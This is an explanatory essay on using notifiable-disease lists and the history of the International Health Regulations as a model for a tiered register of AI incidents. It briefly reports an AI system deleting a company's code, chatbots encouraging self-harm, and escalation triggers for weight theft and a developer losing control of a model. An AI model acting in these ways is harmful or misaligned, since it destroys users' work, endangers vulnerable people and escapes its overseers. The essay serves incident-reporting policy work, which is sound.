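# Notifiable-disease lists as a model for a tiered register of reportable AI incidents

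## What a notifiable disease is, and what a register of AI incidents would copy

A notifiable disease is one for which doctors, laboratories or health departments report cases to a health authority, either because the law requires them to or because they have agreed to. Measles, plague and tuberculosis are notifiable in the United States, as are some noninfectious conditions, such as silicosis and lead in the blood. National governments keep lists of these diseases, and states and provinces often keep their own. At the international level, the World Health Organization (WHO) has binding rules, the International Health Regulations (IHR), on reporting and responding to health threats that cross borders.

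AI incident reporting is less settled. The European Union and California now require some companies to report some harmful events to a public body, while volunteers and researchers collect others from the news. Under the proposal examined here, an authority would run AI reporting the way health agencies run disease reporting. It would publish a fixed list of the kinds of AI incident that somebody must report, sort them into tiers by urgency, and revise the list at set intervals. Whether this would work depends on what makes the disease lists work, and a single case shows most of how they operate.

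### One case, from a hospital laboratory to WHO

In late October 2025 an older resident of Grays Harbor County, Washington, who kept ducks and chickens, fell ill with a fever and a cough. *Fatal Human Case of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N5)*, by Kibiger, Oltean and colleagues, describes the illness by numbered days, which can be converted to calendar dates using the date of death in King County's *First Human Case of Influenza A(H5N5) Virus Infection Confirmed in Washington State* (2025). The patient went to an emergency department on 25 October, where a nose swab tested negative for influenza, as did further swabs in two hospitals over the next two weeks. On 9 November a third hospital sampled fluid from the lungs as well as the nose, and both samples contained influenza A. Two days later a University of Washington laboratory identified the subtype as H5, a bird flu, and the local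 health authority heard the same day. The state's own laboratory confirmed the finding on 13 November. WHO received notice on 15 November, according to its *Avian Influenza A(H5N5)* (2025). The patient, the first person known to have caught H5N5, died on 21 November.

The H5 result took four days to reach WHO, but seventeen days passed between the first hospital visit and the first report. Kibiger and colleagues attribute that delay to the early negative tests. A duty to report has no effect until somebody recognises a case, and recognition could easily be the slow part for AI incidents too. Once the report arrived, officials identified about 135 people who might have caught the virus, monitored nearly all of them for symptoms, and found no further infections.

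The steps in this chain have different legal force. *How We Conduct Case Surveillance*, from the national agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the sequence in the United States. State law requires hospitals, doctors and laboratories to report cases to their health department. Their reports name the patient so that officials can arrange treatment and trace contacts. Local departments must then report the most urgent cases to the state. For example, the 2019 text of Washington State's *WAC 246-101-510*, since revised, required them to tell the state immediately of any case of a novel influenza strain, even a suspected one.

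The next step, from the state to CDC, is voluntary, but all fifty states take part, along with five territories, New York City and the District of Columbia. The arrangement probably works well because a health department has little to lose by sending in its counts. American officials call a disease *reportable* if state law requires doctors and laboratories to report it, and *notifiable* if states have agreed to pass reports of it on to CDC, with direct identifiers such as the name removed. (English and Australian lists use "notifiable" for the legal duty.) As CDC explains, some nationally notifiable diseases are not reportable in every state, and states require reports of some diseases that the national list omits.

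The last step is binding again, this time on the country. CDC assesses the event under Annex 2 of the IHR, which sets out which events a state must report to WHO. The government has 48 hours to assess a possible international emergency and 24 more to report it. A human infection with a new influenza subtype needs little assessment because it is on the always-notify list, a few diseases for which even a single case must be reported to WHO, whatever the context. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), but it still notified WHO of three more H5 infections in Washington State, one of them fatal, between 16 October and 4 November of that year (WHO, *Influenza A(H5N1)*, 2026).

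The chain is shorter in England, where doctors report to local teams of the national agency, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). *Notifiable diseases*, a UKHSA poster for doctors, sets a 24-hour limit for reporting urgent cases by telephone and advises anyone in doubt about an unlisted condition to ring the local team.

### Cases and outbreaks

The Washington patient was reportable as a single case, but some entries cover outbreaks instead. The Australian Capital Territory's list, in ACT Government's *Public Health (Notifiable Conditions) Determination 2026 (No 1)* (2026), includes gastroenteritis when two or more people in an institution have it within 24 hours. A single case with no identified infection isn't notifiable. The American list has entries for foodborne and waterborne outbreaks, and CDC (2026) leaves it to state and local health departments to decide what an outbreak is. Clustering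 can also change how urgently a listed disease is reported. Several linked cases of brucellosis, a bacterial infection that people catch mostly from animals, call for a report to CDC by phone within 24 hours, while a single case can wait for the next routine transmission.

Any AI register would face the same choice of what unit to report. An entry that covered only single events could capture one fake nude image but would be poorly suited to a service that produces thousands an hour.

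### The four working parts

Behind the case above are four pieces of machinery, and a register of AI incidents would have to copy or replace each of them.

The most visible part of a notifiable-disease system is its tiered list. CDC's 2026 protocol has three tiers: a telephone call within four hours, a call within 24 hours, and routine electronic notice. Smallpox is in the four-hour tier, measles in the 24-hour tier and Lyme disease in the routine one. The tier can also depend on the circumstances. Plague is routine unless somebody suspects a deliberate release, which moves it to the four-hour tier. State tiers can differ from national ones. The January 2026 amendments in Oregon Public Health Division's *What Is to Be Reported and When* (2026) list brucellosis among the conditions to report immediately, and the summary of the change includes no exception for single cases.

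A list also needs a procedure for revising it. In the United States, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, the state officials' professional body, recommends additions and deletions every year with CDC's advice. McIntyre (2026) told the states in *2026 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* that, for 2026, CDC had added child deaths from COVID-19 and disease from the Oropouche virus, and dropped "dengue-like illness".

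A notifiable-disease list also relies on case definitions, the written criteria for deciding whether an occurrence counts. CDC says these criteria are for counting cases consistently across the country and that doctors should not use them to diagnose or treat anyone. The criteria define grades such as confirmed, probable and suspected, and the national protocol specifies which grades states should report to CDC for each entry on the list. For measles, states notify CDC only of confirmed cases. For SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, they notify CDC of every case before anyone has graded it.

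The remaining part is a particular person's duty to report by a deadline. The 2019 text of Washington State's *WAC 246-101-101* put the duty first on the patient's principal health care provider, and then on any other provider in attendance unless someone had already reported. Providers had three business days to report a case of AIDS.

This last part looks the hardest to copy. A doctor who reports measles did not cause it, but the party that knows most about an AI incident will often be the company whose product did the damage, which gives it a reason not to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that if reports to a voluntary scheme go straight to a regulator that can impose fines, the companies responsible may not send any. They conclude that learning from accidents and holding companies to account usually require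 separate systems. Disease reporting has mostly avoided this conflict between learning and accountability.

### AI incidents and the databases that collect them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Wei and Heim cite a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Some definitions, including theirs, also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If a permission check had blocked the deletion, the event would have been a near miss. Wei and Heim found no consensus on the definition as of July 2025.

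Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from voluntary databases. The AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC accept submissions from anyone and review them before publication, but neither offers any incentive to submit (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents in May 2024 and 1,200 by October 2025, based on 5,300 reports, mostly from the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them automatically.

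These collections share the biases of news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered by English-language media and under-represent slow harms spread over many people. Reporting can also be slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database.

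The lack of a case definition distorts the counts most. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in a US user, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two entries, each describing one suicide. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the twelve described individual people, three reported safety tests in which researchers had deliberately elicited harmful answers, and three were composite accounts covering many users. A disease registry could not work if an entry could mean one patient, a laboratory exercise or a hundred thousand patients.

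The databases are still useful because they pick up events that no law covers and no committee thought to list. In that respect they are more like event-based surveillance than a notifiable-disease list. In event-based surveillance, health agencies search news and rumours for outbreaks without waiting for official case reports.

### Who has made the comparison

Several groups have drawn on public health in their work on AI incidents, each using a different part of it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows most directly from the disease lists. It sets out a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and models the third criterion on the always-notify list. That criterion has three triggers: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; someone extracts a model's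 weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system); or the developer loses control of the model. Any one of these escalates the incident immediately, whether or not harm has occurred. The rest of the flowchart also draws on other fields, including EU financial regulation, the source of its rule for grouping related incidents.

Epidemiologists routinely correct case counts for late reports and for the size of the population at risk. Abraham and colleagues apply the same corrections to AI incident counts and add one for surges of media attention. They also ask experts to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". These methods apply to reports already received and don't determine what anyone should have to report.

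Mengesha and colleagues come closer to the case definition. They ask analysts to write a precise question before counting anything, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for the subjects at risk, their opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. This question resembles a disease definition, but each analyst writes a new one to suit the purpose, whereas a health agency fixes one definition in advance for everyone to use. All three papers came out of one programme, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and the last two share several authors, so they are less independent than they look.

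Other writers have compared AI reporting with reporting systems in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the term "adverse event reporting" from medicine and cites as one precedent the US system for reporting ill effects after vaccination. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. It proposed mandatory reporting for certain incidents, voluntary and public reporting alongside it, and a standard classification for all three. This proposal is perhaps the closest in structure to a disease register, though CSET did not base it on one. Wei and Heim studied nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, but not disease notification.

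The omission is understandable because in most of those industries, as in AI, a company runs the plant or sells the product that does the harm, whereas measles does not come from a company. Reporting on medicines and vaccines may therefore be the better model for some purposes. The two kinds of system can overlap, however, since the Australian Capital Territory's list includes "Adverse Event Following Immunisation" alongside diseases such as anthrax.

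No published work appears to propose the full scheme for AI, which would combine a tiered list, a fixed revision cycle, a case definition for each entry, and a named party required to report by a deadline. Gomez and colleagues' three triggers come closest to a starting list.

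## How the international list changed from 1851 to 2005

The always-notify list, on which Gomez and colleagues modelled their triggers for AI incidents, dates only from 2005. For more than a century before that, governments relied on a short list of named diseases and a duty to tell other countries about outbreaks. They maintained the list badly, removing three diseases and adding none between 1951 and 2005. As a result, China had no duty to report severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and deadly disease, when it broke out there in 2002.

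### Trade and the first three diseases

Cholera epidemics swept Europe between 1830 and 1847, and each government responded with its own quarantine rules, which delayed ships and cost merchants money. In 1851 European states met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference, hoping to keep disease out with less damage to trade. They discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever. According to WHO's *Global Crises* (2000), a paper on reforming the rules, governments held ten conferences and negotiated eight conventions by the end of the century, but most of the conventions never came into force. The 1892 convention covered only cholera, and an 1897 convention dealt with plague.

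*From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (Fidler, 2005) describes the bargain on which the conventions rested. A government had to notify the others of outbreaks of the listed diseases. In return, the others could not impose stricter measures on its ships and travellers than the treaties allowed. The preamble to the 1893 convention gave the aim as protecting public health "without uselessly obstructing commercial transactions and passenger traffic".

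Trade also determined which diseases went on the list. Fidler argues that the main concern was how quarantines against "Asiatic diseases", as people then called them, burdened European and North American commerce. Europeans regarded cholera, plague and yellow fever as foreign diseases that arrived with ships and travellers. Ports had little reason to hold a ship over a disease already common in Europe, and no such disease entered the main convention until 1926, when governments added epidemics of typhus and smallpox. The countries of the Americas had agreed a much longer list in 1924 that included influenza and polio, so medical ignorance does not explain why the main convention's list was short.

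A government that reports plague can lose a great deal, unlike a doctor who reports measles. WHO put India's losses from its 1994 plague outbreak at $1.7 billion and blamed them on overreaction by other countries. An AI company is in a similar position to the government, because it can be penalized as a result of its own report. The sanitary conventions tried to solve this problem by limiting the restrictions that other countries could impose. An AI law could similarly limit penalties, for example by reducing fines for incidents that a company reports promptly. The precedent isn't encouraging, though, because by the late 1960s WHO officials were complaining that governments routinely broke the rules, both by hiding their own outbreaks and by imposing excessive restrictions on countries that admitted theirs.

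### From six diseases to three

In 1951 WHO replaced twelve earlier agreements with a single set of International Sanitary Regulations. The regulations (reproduced in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library) defined six "quarantinable diseases": plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever, a bacterial infection that lice and ticks spread. WHO replaced these rules in 1969 with the first International Health Regulations.

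The 1969 text, published in the United Nations treaty series, lists four "diseases subject to the Regulations": cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. The 1951 version had also included typhus and relapsing fever. The United Nations announcement of the 2005 rules, reprinted by Scoop as *UN Health Assembly Approves New Regulations for Public Health Emergencies* (2005), gives six diseases for the 1969 version, probably because its writer carried the figure over from 1951. *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (Whelan, 2008) also gives six for "the original regulations", which is correct if Whelan meant the 1951 version.

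The list shrank again in 1981, when the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, removed smallpox because it no longer existed outside laboratories. That left cholera, plague and yellow fever, the three diseases that the delegates had discussed in 1851.

WHO had a procedure for adding diseases. Its constitution allows the Assembly to adopt regulations that bind every member state except those that opt out, which is far quicker than negotiating a treaty. But member states had little interest in using this procedure. Fidler points out that vaccines, antibiotics and clean water had made rich countries less afraid of infection, and that WHO preferred to fight diseases at their source. One expert complained in 1969 that the rules left out many infections that were just as likely to cross borders, and another in 1974 called the listed ones "the pestilential diseases of the past".

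Officials considered making AIDS notifiable to WHO but decided against it, partly because governments weren't reporting the diseases already on the list. WHO's legal counsel, Claude-Henri Vignes, argued in 1989 that the organisation could not adopt binding regulations fast enough to meet immediate needs.

WHO could do almost nothing about an unreported outbreak, because the rules allowed it to act only on information from the affected government. It departed from this rule once, in 1970, when the Director-General published news of a cholera outbreak in Guinea that the government had not reported. He admitted that the regulations did not support doing so.

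In *Global Crises*, WHO blamed the outdated rules on the lack of a mandatory review process. This supports revising an AI register at set intervals, since the power to update the list was not enough. But regular reviews would not have stopped governments from hiding cholera, which was on the list the whole time.

### Syndromes in place of diseases

In May 1995 the Assembly ordered a revision. That December WHO brought together public health experts to consider the lessons of three recent outbreaks. WHO's *Revision and updating of the International Health Regulations* (1999) identifies these as cholera in Peru in 1991, plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 1995. Ebola was not on the international list. The experts proposed that governments report *syndromes*, or groups of symptoms, immediately, without waiting for a laboratory to find the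 cause.

WHO's draft of January 1998 accordingly replaced the named diseases with five syndromes: acute haemorrhagic fever, acute respiratory syndrome, acute diarrhoeal syndrome, acute jaundice syndrome and acute neurological syndrome. A further entry covered "other notifiable syndromes". Governments would not have had to report every case of diarrhoea, because the duty applied only to occurrences of urgent international importance. To help them judge, the draft gave five criteria:

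- rapid transmission in the community
- an unexpectedly high death rate among cases
- a newly recognised syndrome
- a high political or media profile
- restrictions on trade and travel

WHO piloted the idea before asking states to adopt it. The pilot covered 21 countries according to WHO's early reports and 22 according to later ones. The countries came from every WHO region, had extensive international links and ran disease surveillance systems of varying quality. WHO wanted to learn whether the criteria and the case definitions for each syndrome worked, and what practical problems arose in the countries and at its own headquarters. WHO's reports differ on whether the study began in late 1997 or early 1998. Some countries were not ready to start on time, and by January 1999 WHO had received so little information that its advisers recommended extending the study to March, when it ended.

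WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2001) gives two reasons for dropping syndromes. Countries in the field test had found them difficult to report, and WHO could not link them to preset rules for controlling their spread. The paper states both reasons in one sentence, without figures, so it is hard to tell how difficult reporting was.

The second reason, which would have applied even with perfect reporting, was that a syndrome has no single set of suitable control measures. The old regulations attached particular measures to particular diseases, such as killing rats on ships to stop plague and killing insects on aircraft to stop yellow fever. But acute jaundice might be yellow fever, which mosquitoes carry, or viral hepatitis, which they don't. The 1998 draft tried to avoid this problem by replacing the detailed limits with a general principle that control measures should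 rest on scientific risk assessment. The committee that reviewed the draft that November, however, wanted to keep fixed maximum measures as well as syndromes, and the two were incompatible.

An AI register would face a version of this problem. An entry such as "a death to which an AI system contributed" is like a syndrome. It can cover causes nobody has thought of, but the authority receiving the report cannot know in advance how to respond. An entry for the theft of a model's weights is more like a named disease, and the authority could prepare a response before any case occurred. WHO's conclusion applied only to binding international rules, and it still considered syndromic reporting valuable within a national system.

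### The decision tree and the slipping deadlines

After the pilot failed, WHO moved further away from using a list of diseases. By January 2000 it was proposing that governments notify it of all international public health events, though at the end of the year it had still not decided whether to include non-infectious ones. WHO explained in *Global Crises*, from December 2000, that in a world of new and re-emerging infections, "any disease list could become obsolete the day after it was printed". It added that whether a case of a disease is an international danger also depends on circumstances such as the size of the outbreak and its distance from a border or an airport.

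Governments would therefore need a test for deciding which events to report. An early version had nine factors, including an unexpectedly high death rate, the country's ability to contain the event, and the likelihood that other countries would impose trade barriers. WHO had tried this version out during the syndrome pilot, so the failed study did contribute something to its successor. By January 2001 WHO was calling the test a decision tree. An early draft of it, the *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies* (2017), has four main questions and no list of diseases. (The year is that of the online copy. The draft itself is undated, and presumably older than 2004.)

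WHO had not entirely abandoned lists. *Global Crises* proposed a "dual approach", in which the new rules "may reference a list" of important diseases alongside the open-ended duty. A month later, the list was only a possible "supplementary guide". In March 2003, WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) reported that WHO had developed its notification criteria with the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control and that member states were testing them.

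Meanwhile the date for finishing kept moving.

| When WHO set the target | Target for completing or submitting the revision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1998 | Fidler |
| January 1998 | 1999 | Fidler |
| July 1998 | 1999–2000 | Fidler |
| April 1999 | 2002 | WHO |
| July 2000 | 2003 | Fidler |
| January 2001 | May 2004 | WHO |
| January 2003 | 2005 | WHO |

The syndrome pilot accounts for some of the delay. Fidler also blames the growing scope of the rules. Rules on three diseases had overlapped very little with international trade law, but a duty covering any serious health risk, perhaps including chemical and nuclear ones, could affect many goods. WHO spent years checking its proposals against World Trade Organization agreements. It also had to replace the old maximum measures, since nobody could write them in advance for an unknown disease. It chose to issue recommendations for each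 emergency as it arose.

WHO changed how it worked before the new rules were in place. From 1997 it ran a network that gathered outbreak reports from unofficial sources as well as governments, and it had investigated 745 reports by January 2001. Fidler suggests that the network's success may have made the legal revision seem less urgent.

### SARS

The first known cases of SARS occurred in southern China's Guangdong province in November 2002. By January provincial health officials were investigating an unusual pneumonia, but they kept their findings from the public. WHO's Beijing office learned of the outbreak on 10 February 2003 from an email, not from the government. The next day the Chinese health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.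 Officials continued to conceal cases in Beijing until April, when a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the city's hospitals had far more cases than the ministry admitted. The government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. By July SARS had infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

China broke no international reporting rule by keeping quiet about SARS in the first months of the outbreak, because the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Fidler (2004), in *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, cites the "legal irrelevance" of the rules to SARS as proof that a disease-by-disease approach was too rigid.

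The abandoned 1998 draft would probably have done better, since one of its entries was "acute respiratory syndrome". By early 2003 the outbreak was spreading fast and nobody had recognised the syndrome before, so it met at least two of the draft's criteria for urgency. If governments had adopted the draft on schedule, China would very likely have had a duty to report the outbreak. The entry was too vague to support fixed control measures, but it could still have required a government to report.

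China might not have reported SARS even if the rules had required it. In its report of 24 March 2003, while SARS was spreading, WHO described the fear of losing trade and tourism as one of the major obstacles to making the existing rules work. Governments have that fear whether or not a disease is listed. The same report describes how, in the largest Ebola outbreak recorded up to that time, the affected country notified WHO as soon as it suspected the first cases. WHO sent help promptly, and the country's borders stayed open throughout. This suggests that those who expect useful help may report even bad news, and AI regulators could try to offer such help to those who report incidents.

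SARS clearly affected the negotiations, though more narrowly than some accounts imply. Whelan, the Irish diplomat who chaired the final talks, writes that SARS made the revision urgent because a single case in any city was enough to hurt that city's commerce. Fidler calls the outbreak the "tipping point". But WHO had already put the 2005 deadline to its Executive Board in January 2003, before its Beijing office heard of the disease, so SARS did not produce the deadline. WHO had missed every earlier target but met this one, probably because SARS persuaded governments to take the date seriously.

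In May 2003 the Assembly set up a working group of governments to finish revising the regulations. WHO circulated its first complete draft in January 2004 and consulted the regions from March to July. According to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2004), delegates from 155 states met in Geneva from 1 to 12 November. An outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in Asia that year gave them another reason to hurry.

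The talks still came close to failing. The first session ended without an agreed text, and Whelan wrote a new one over the winter. At the second session, in February 2005, the delegates worked into the early hours of a Sunday before she adjourned the talks. By then governments disagreed most about the deliberate release of biological, chemical or radioactive material, extra measures that states might impose on travellers, and whether a state could opt out of parts of the rules. These questions had little to do with which diseases to report. Governments reached agreement at about five in the morning on 14 May, and the Assembly adopted the regulations on 23 May 2005.

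### The return of the list

The draft of January 2004 had no disease list. It required governments to assess events using the decision tree's four questions and notify WHO of any event that got two yes answers. Eight months later a list was back. WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004) shows that governments generally accepted the decision tree, and some were content with it alone, but many pressed for a list of specific diseases beside it. Those governments disagreed about whether the list should bind them or only guide them. One suggestion was for a special committee to recommend the entries and review them periodically.

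WHO's summary doesn't record why so many governments wanted a list. A likely reason is that an official with a confirmed case of a listed disease, such as smallpox, does not need to persuade a minister that the event is serious and unexpected. A list would also have been familiar, since most health ministries already had their own.

The revised draft of September 2004 used the list in two ways. WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the text that Whelan put forward in January 2005, kept this part unchanged. A single case of any of three diseases would require notification: smallpox, SARS, and polio "occurring in an area following eradication". Governments would also have to put any event involving nine other diseases through the decision tree. These included Ebola, Lassa fever, inhalational anthrax, cholera, yellow fever and pneumonic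 plague. The diseases that had made up the whole list since 1981 would no longer require automatic notification.

New subtypes of human influenza are on the final always-notify list but not in the January text, so negotiators must have added them in the last four months of negotiations. An expert group on this annex, led by Preben Aavitsland of Norway, met on 17 and 18 February and may have made the change.

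Outbreaks explain why SARS is on the new list. The disease was unknown when the revision began, and it was on the list in the first draft that had one. Influenza seems to fit this explanation too, judging by its timing. Outbreaks are also a common explanation for the list as a whole, and the UN announcement can be read this way. It describes the rules as "spurred on by outbreaks", especially of bird flu and SARS, and then presents polio and SARS as examples of what they now cover.

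Polio doesn't fit nearly as well. It was an old disease, and the Assembly had resolved in 1988 to eradicate it. The draft gives no separate reason for listing it, but the wording of the entry is revealing. A case would have required automatic notification only in an area that had already got rid of the disease, and not in a country where the virus still circulated. The purpose, then, was apparently to protect the gains of the eradication programme by raising the alarm whenever polio came back. The decision tree used similar reasoning, since one of its examples of an unexpected event was a disease that a country had already eliminated. Recent events may have strengthened the case. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination, and the virus spread from there to countries that had been free of it. Even so, the entry follows from the goal of eradication more than from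 any one outbreak. (The adopted text specifies wild-type poliovirus, which excludes the weakened virus in the oral vaccine.)

Smallpox came off the list in 1981 because it had been eradicated. It went back on in 2004, although no outbreak had occurred since, because the purpose of an entry had changed. Under the old rules, an entry mainly governed what ports could do about a disease in circulation, whereas under the new ones it served as an alarm. A single case of smallpox would now mean an accident, an attack or a failure of eradication. An AI register could likewise include events that have never happened, if one occurrence would be alarming enough.

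The revision began as a response to outbreaks, since the 1995 experts were reacting to cholera, plague and Ebola. In December 2000, two years before SARS, WHO had already proposed combining a list with an open-ended test, and the list survived because governments asked for it in 2004. SARS became one of the diseases on the list and created much of the political pressure to finish the revision.

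## The 2005 rule: four diseases always reported and a test for the rest

The 2005 regulations took effect in June 2007. Under them, each government designates a national focal point, an office that sends reports to WHO and that WHO can reach at any hour. Annex 2 is a one-page flowchart, followed by guide questions, for deciding which events a government must report. It combines two approaches that governments had argued over: a short list of diseases to report at once, and a test for everything else.

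### Three routes through the flowchart

WHO's *Annex 2 Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* (2008) contains the wording that applied until September 2025. The always-notify list consists of smallpox, polio caused by wild-type poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. Two eradication campaigns and the outbreaks of 2003 and 2004 largely explain the choice. Officials don't have to judge how serious a case of these diseases is, because the flowchart classes every case as unusual and potentially serious. They only have to decide whether the patient has the disease, and a footnote refers them to WHO's case definitions for that.

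The always-assess list contains cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and the viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. Officials must apply the two-of-four test to any event involving these diseases, and they notify WHO only if the event meets it. The list ends with an open entry for "other diseases that are of special national or regional concern", such as dengue, so a government can treat a local disease as listed without anyone amending the text.

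The remaining route is for any other event of potential international concern, including events of unknown cause. These events go through the same test as diseases on the always-assess list, except that in practice somebody must first suspect that an unlisted event matters abroad. "Disease" here covers any illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source", so a chemical spill or a radiation leak can qualify.

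### The two-of-four test

The full text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives eleven guide questions, grouped under the four criteria:

- **Serious public health impact.** Are there many cases or deaths for that place, time or population? Could the impact be high? Does the country need outside help?
- **Unusual or unexpected.** Is the cause unknown, or the illness worse than usual? Had the country already eliminated the disease?
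- **Significant risk of international spread.** Are there linked events in other countries, or anything that makes movement across a border likely?
- **Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.** Have similar events led to restrictions before? Is an exported product the suspected source? Did the event occur at an international gathering or in a busy tourist area? Have foreign officials or international media asked about it?

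A government must notify WHO if an event meets any two of the four criteria, and one yes to a guide question is enough to meet its criterion. This is a low threshold, since eleven of the sixteen combinations of answers on the criteria lead to notification, and enquiries from foreign journalists are enough to meet one criterion. If an event meets fewer than two, officials are to reassess it when they know more.

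The government then has 24 hours to notify WHO, starting when it finishes its assessment rather than when it hears of the event. A separate annex allows 48 hours for the assessment, which makes three days in all, but a slow assessment delays the start of the 24 hours. WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) shows that India, New Zealand, Russia, the United States and Malaysia wanted to write the 48 hours into the notification article itself, counting from when the focal point receives the information. The amendments adopted in 2024 left this out.

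The WHO Director-General decides whether an event is an emergency, with advice from a committee of experts, so notifying WHO does not itself declare one. WHO also cannot make a notification generally available to other governments until certain conditions apply, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. This makes early reporting less risky for countries, and an AI regulator could offer companies similar confidentiality.

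### The Wuhan pneumonia cluster

Governments had added the open route for events like the pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies leaked online. The next day the commission announced 27 cases, seven of them severe, many with links to the Huanan seafood market. It reported no deaths and said it had found no infections among health workers and no clear evidence that the disease spread between people.

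On 30 December a commercial laboratory reported SARS coronavirus in a patient's sample, and doctors were passing the result around. SARS is on the always-notify list, so a confirmed case would have required notification without the two-of-four test. But one commercial result was hardly a confirmed case, and the virus turned out to be a relative of the SARS virus. Officials therefore had some reason to set the SARS entry aside, though they still had to apply the test.

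| Criterion | Answer on 31 December 2019 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact | Yes | Seven of 27 patients were severely ill from an unknown cause, in a city of about 11 million people |
| Unusual or unexpected | Yes | An unknown agent is one of the annex's own examples |
| International spread | Uncertain | There were no known cases abroad and no clear evidence of spread between people, but the city had an international airport |
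| Travel or trade restrictions | Probably yes | SARS, a similar event, had led to restrictions |

An official could have disputed the first answer, since 27 cases of pneumonia is a small number for a large city in winter. But restrictions were likely, and that would have supplied the second yes. The event was notifiable either way, and it would have been even if the disease did not spread between people, which was the point on which the commission was most reassuring.

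WHO first learned of the cluster without a notification, on 31 December, when its Beijing office found the commission's announcement online and its monitoring staff picked up a report of the outbreak from an open source. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January. Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January, by which time they knew of 44 cases, and China says its regular updates to WHO began that day.

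China was a day late if the three-day count starts on 30 December, when the city issued its notices, and just on time if it starts on 31 December, when national experts were in Wuhan. It did miss a separate deadline, which requires a government to give WHO whatever information is available within 24 hours of a request for verification.

The longer delays came before and after those few days. Patients had been falling ill since earlier in December, and a hospital doctor had reported a suspicious group of cases to local officials by 27 December. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but its genome did not become public until 11 January, and officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease spread between people. The regulations require a government to keep sending timely and detailed information after it notifies WHO, but no list or test can enforce that requirement.

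The information still reached WHO faster than in 2003, when China had no duty to report SARS and the first official report came almost three months after the first known cases. In 2019 China had that duty, and the information arrived within about a month of the first known illnesses. But it is hard to credit Annex 2 with much of the improvement, because WHO found the outbreak by monitoring the internet and then asked China about it.

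### Whether officials apply the test alike

The Wuhan answers above reflect one reading of the criteria, and other readers might have answered differently. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, measured how much national officials differ. They sent ten short descriptions of invented events to 193 focal points, and 142 (74%) replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the officials judged the four criteria and then decided whether the rules required notification. Seven public health experts did the same, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it. One of the seven, Preben Aavitsland, had led the expert group on this annex during the 2005 negotiations, so the panel probably had a good idea of what the drafters meant.

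The experts found five events notifiable and four not notifiable, and they disagreed about an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. Between 76% and 91% of focal points agreed with the experts on the five notifiable events, but only 42% to 60% agreed on the four non-notifiable events, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The median focal point identified four of the five notifiable events (a sensitivity of 80%) and correctly ruled out two of the four non-notifiable events (a specificity of 50%).

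One of the five notifiable events was a case of wild polio, which is on the always-notify list. Each of the five events was marked as notifiable by at most 91% of focal points, so at least 9% failed to mark the polio case as notifiable. They had to answer the four criteria for polio too, which may have confused some of them.

Officials agreed most when common sense was enough. They readily saw that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious and that burns from an explosion will not spread abroad. They disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue was serious, and about whether a bacterial infection resistant to every antibiotic was unexpected, given that resistance is growing everywhere. They disagreed most often about international spread. In one invented event, a SARS-like pneumonia had killed health workers, and fewer than 60% of focal points gave the same answer on whether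 it was likely to spread abroad. Most still concluded that they should report it, because it met enough of the other criteria.

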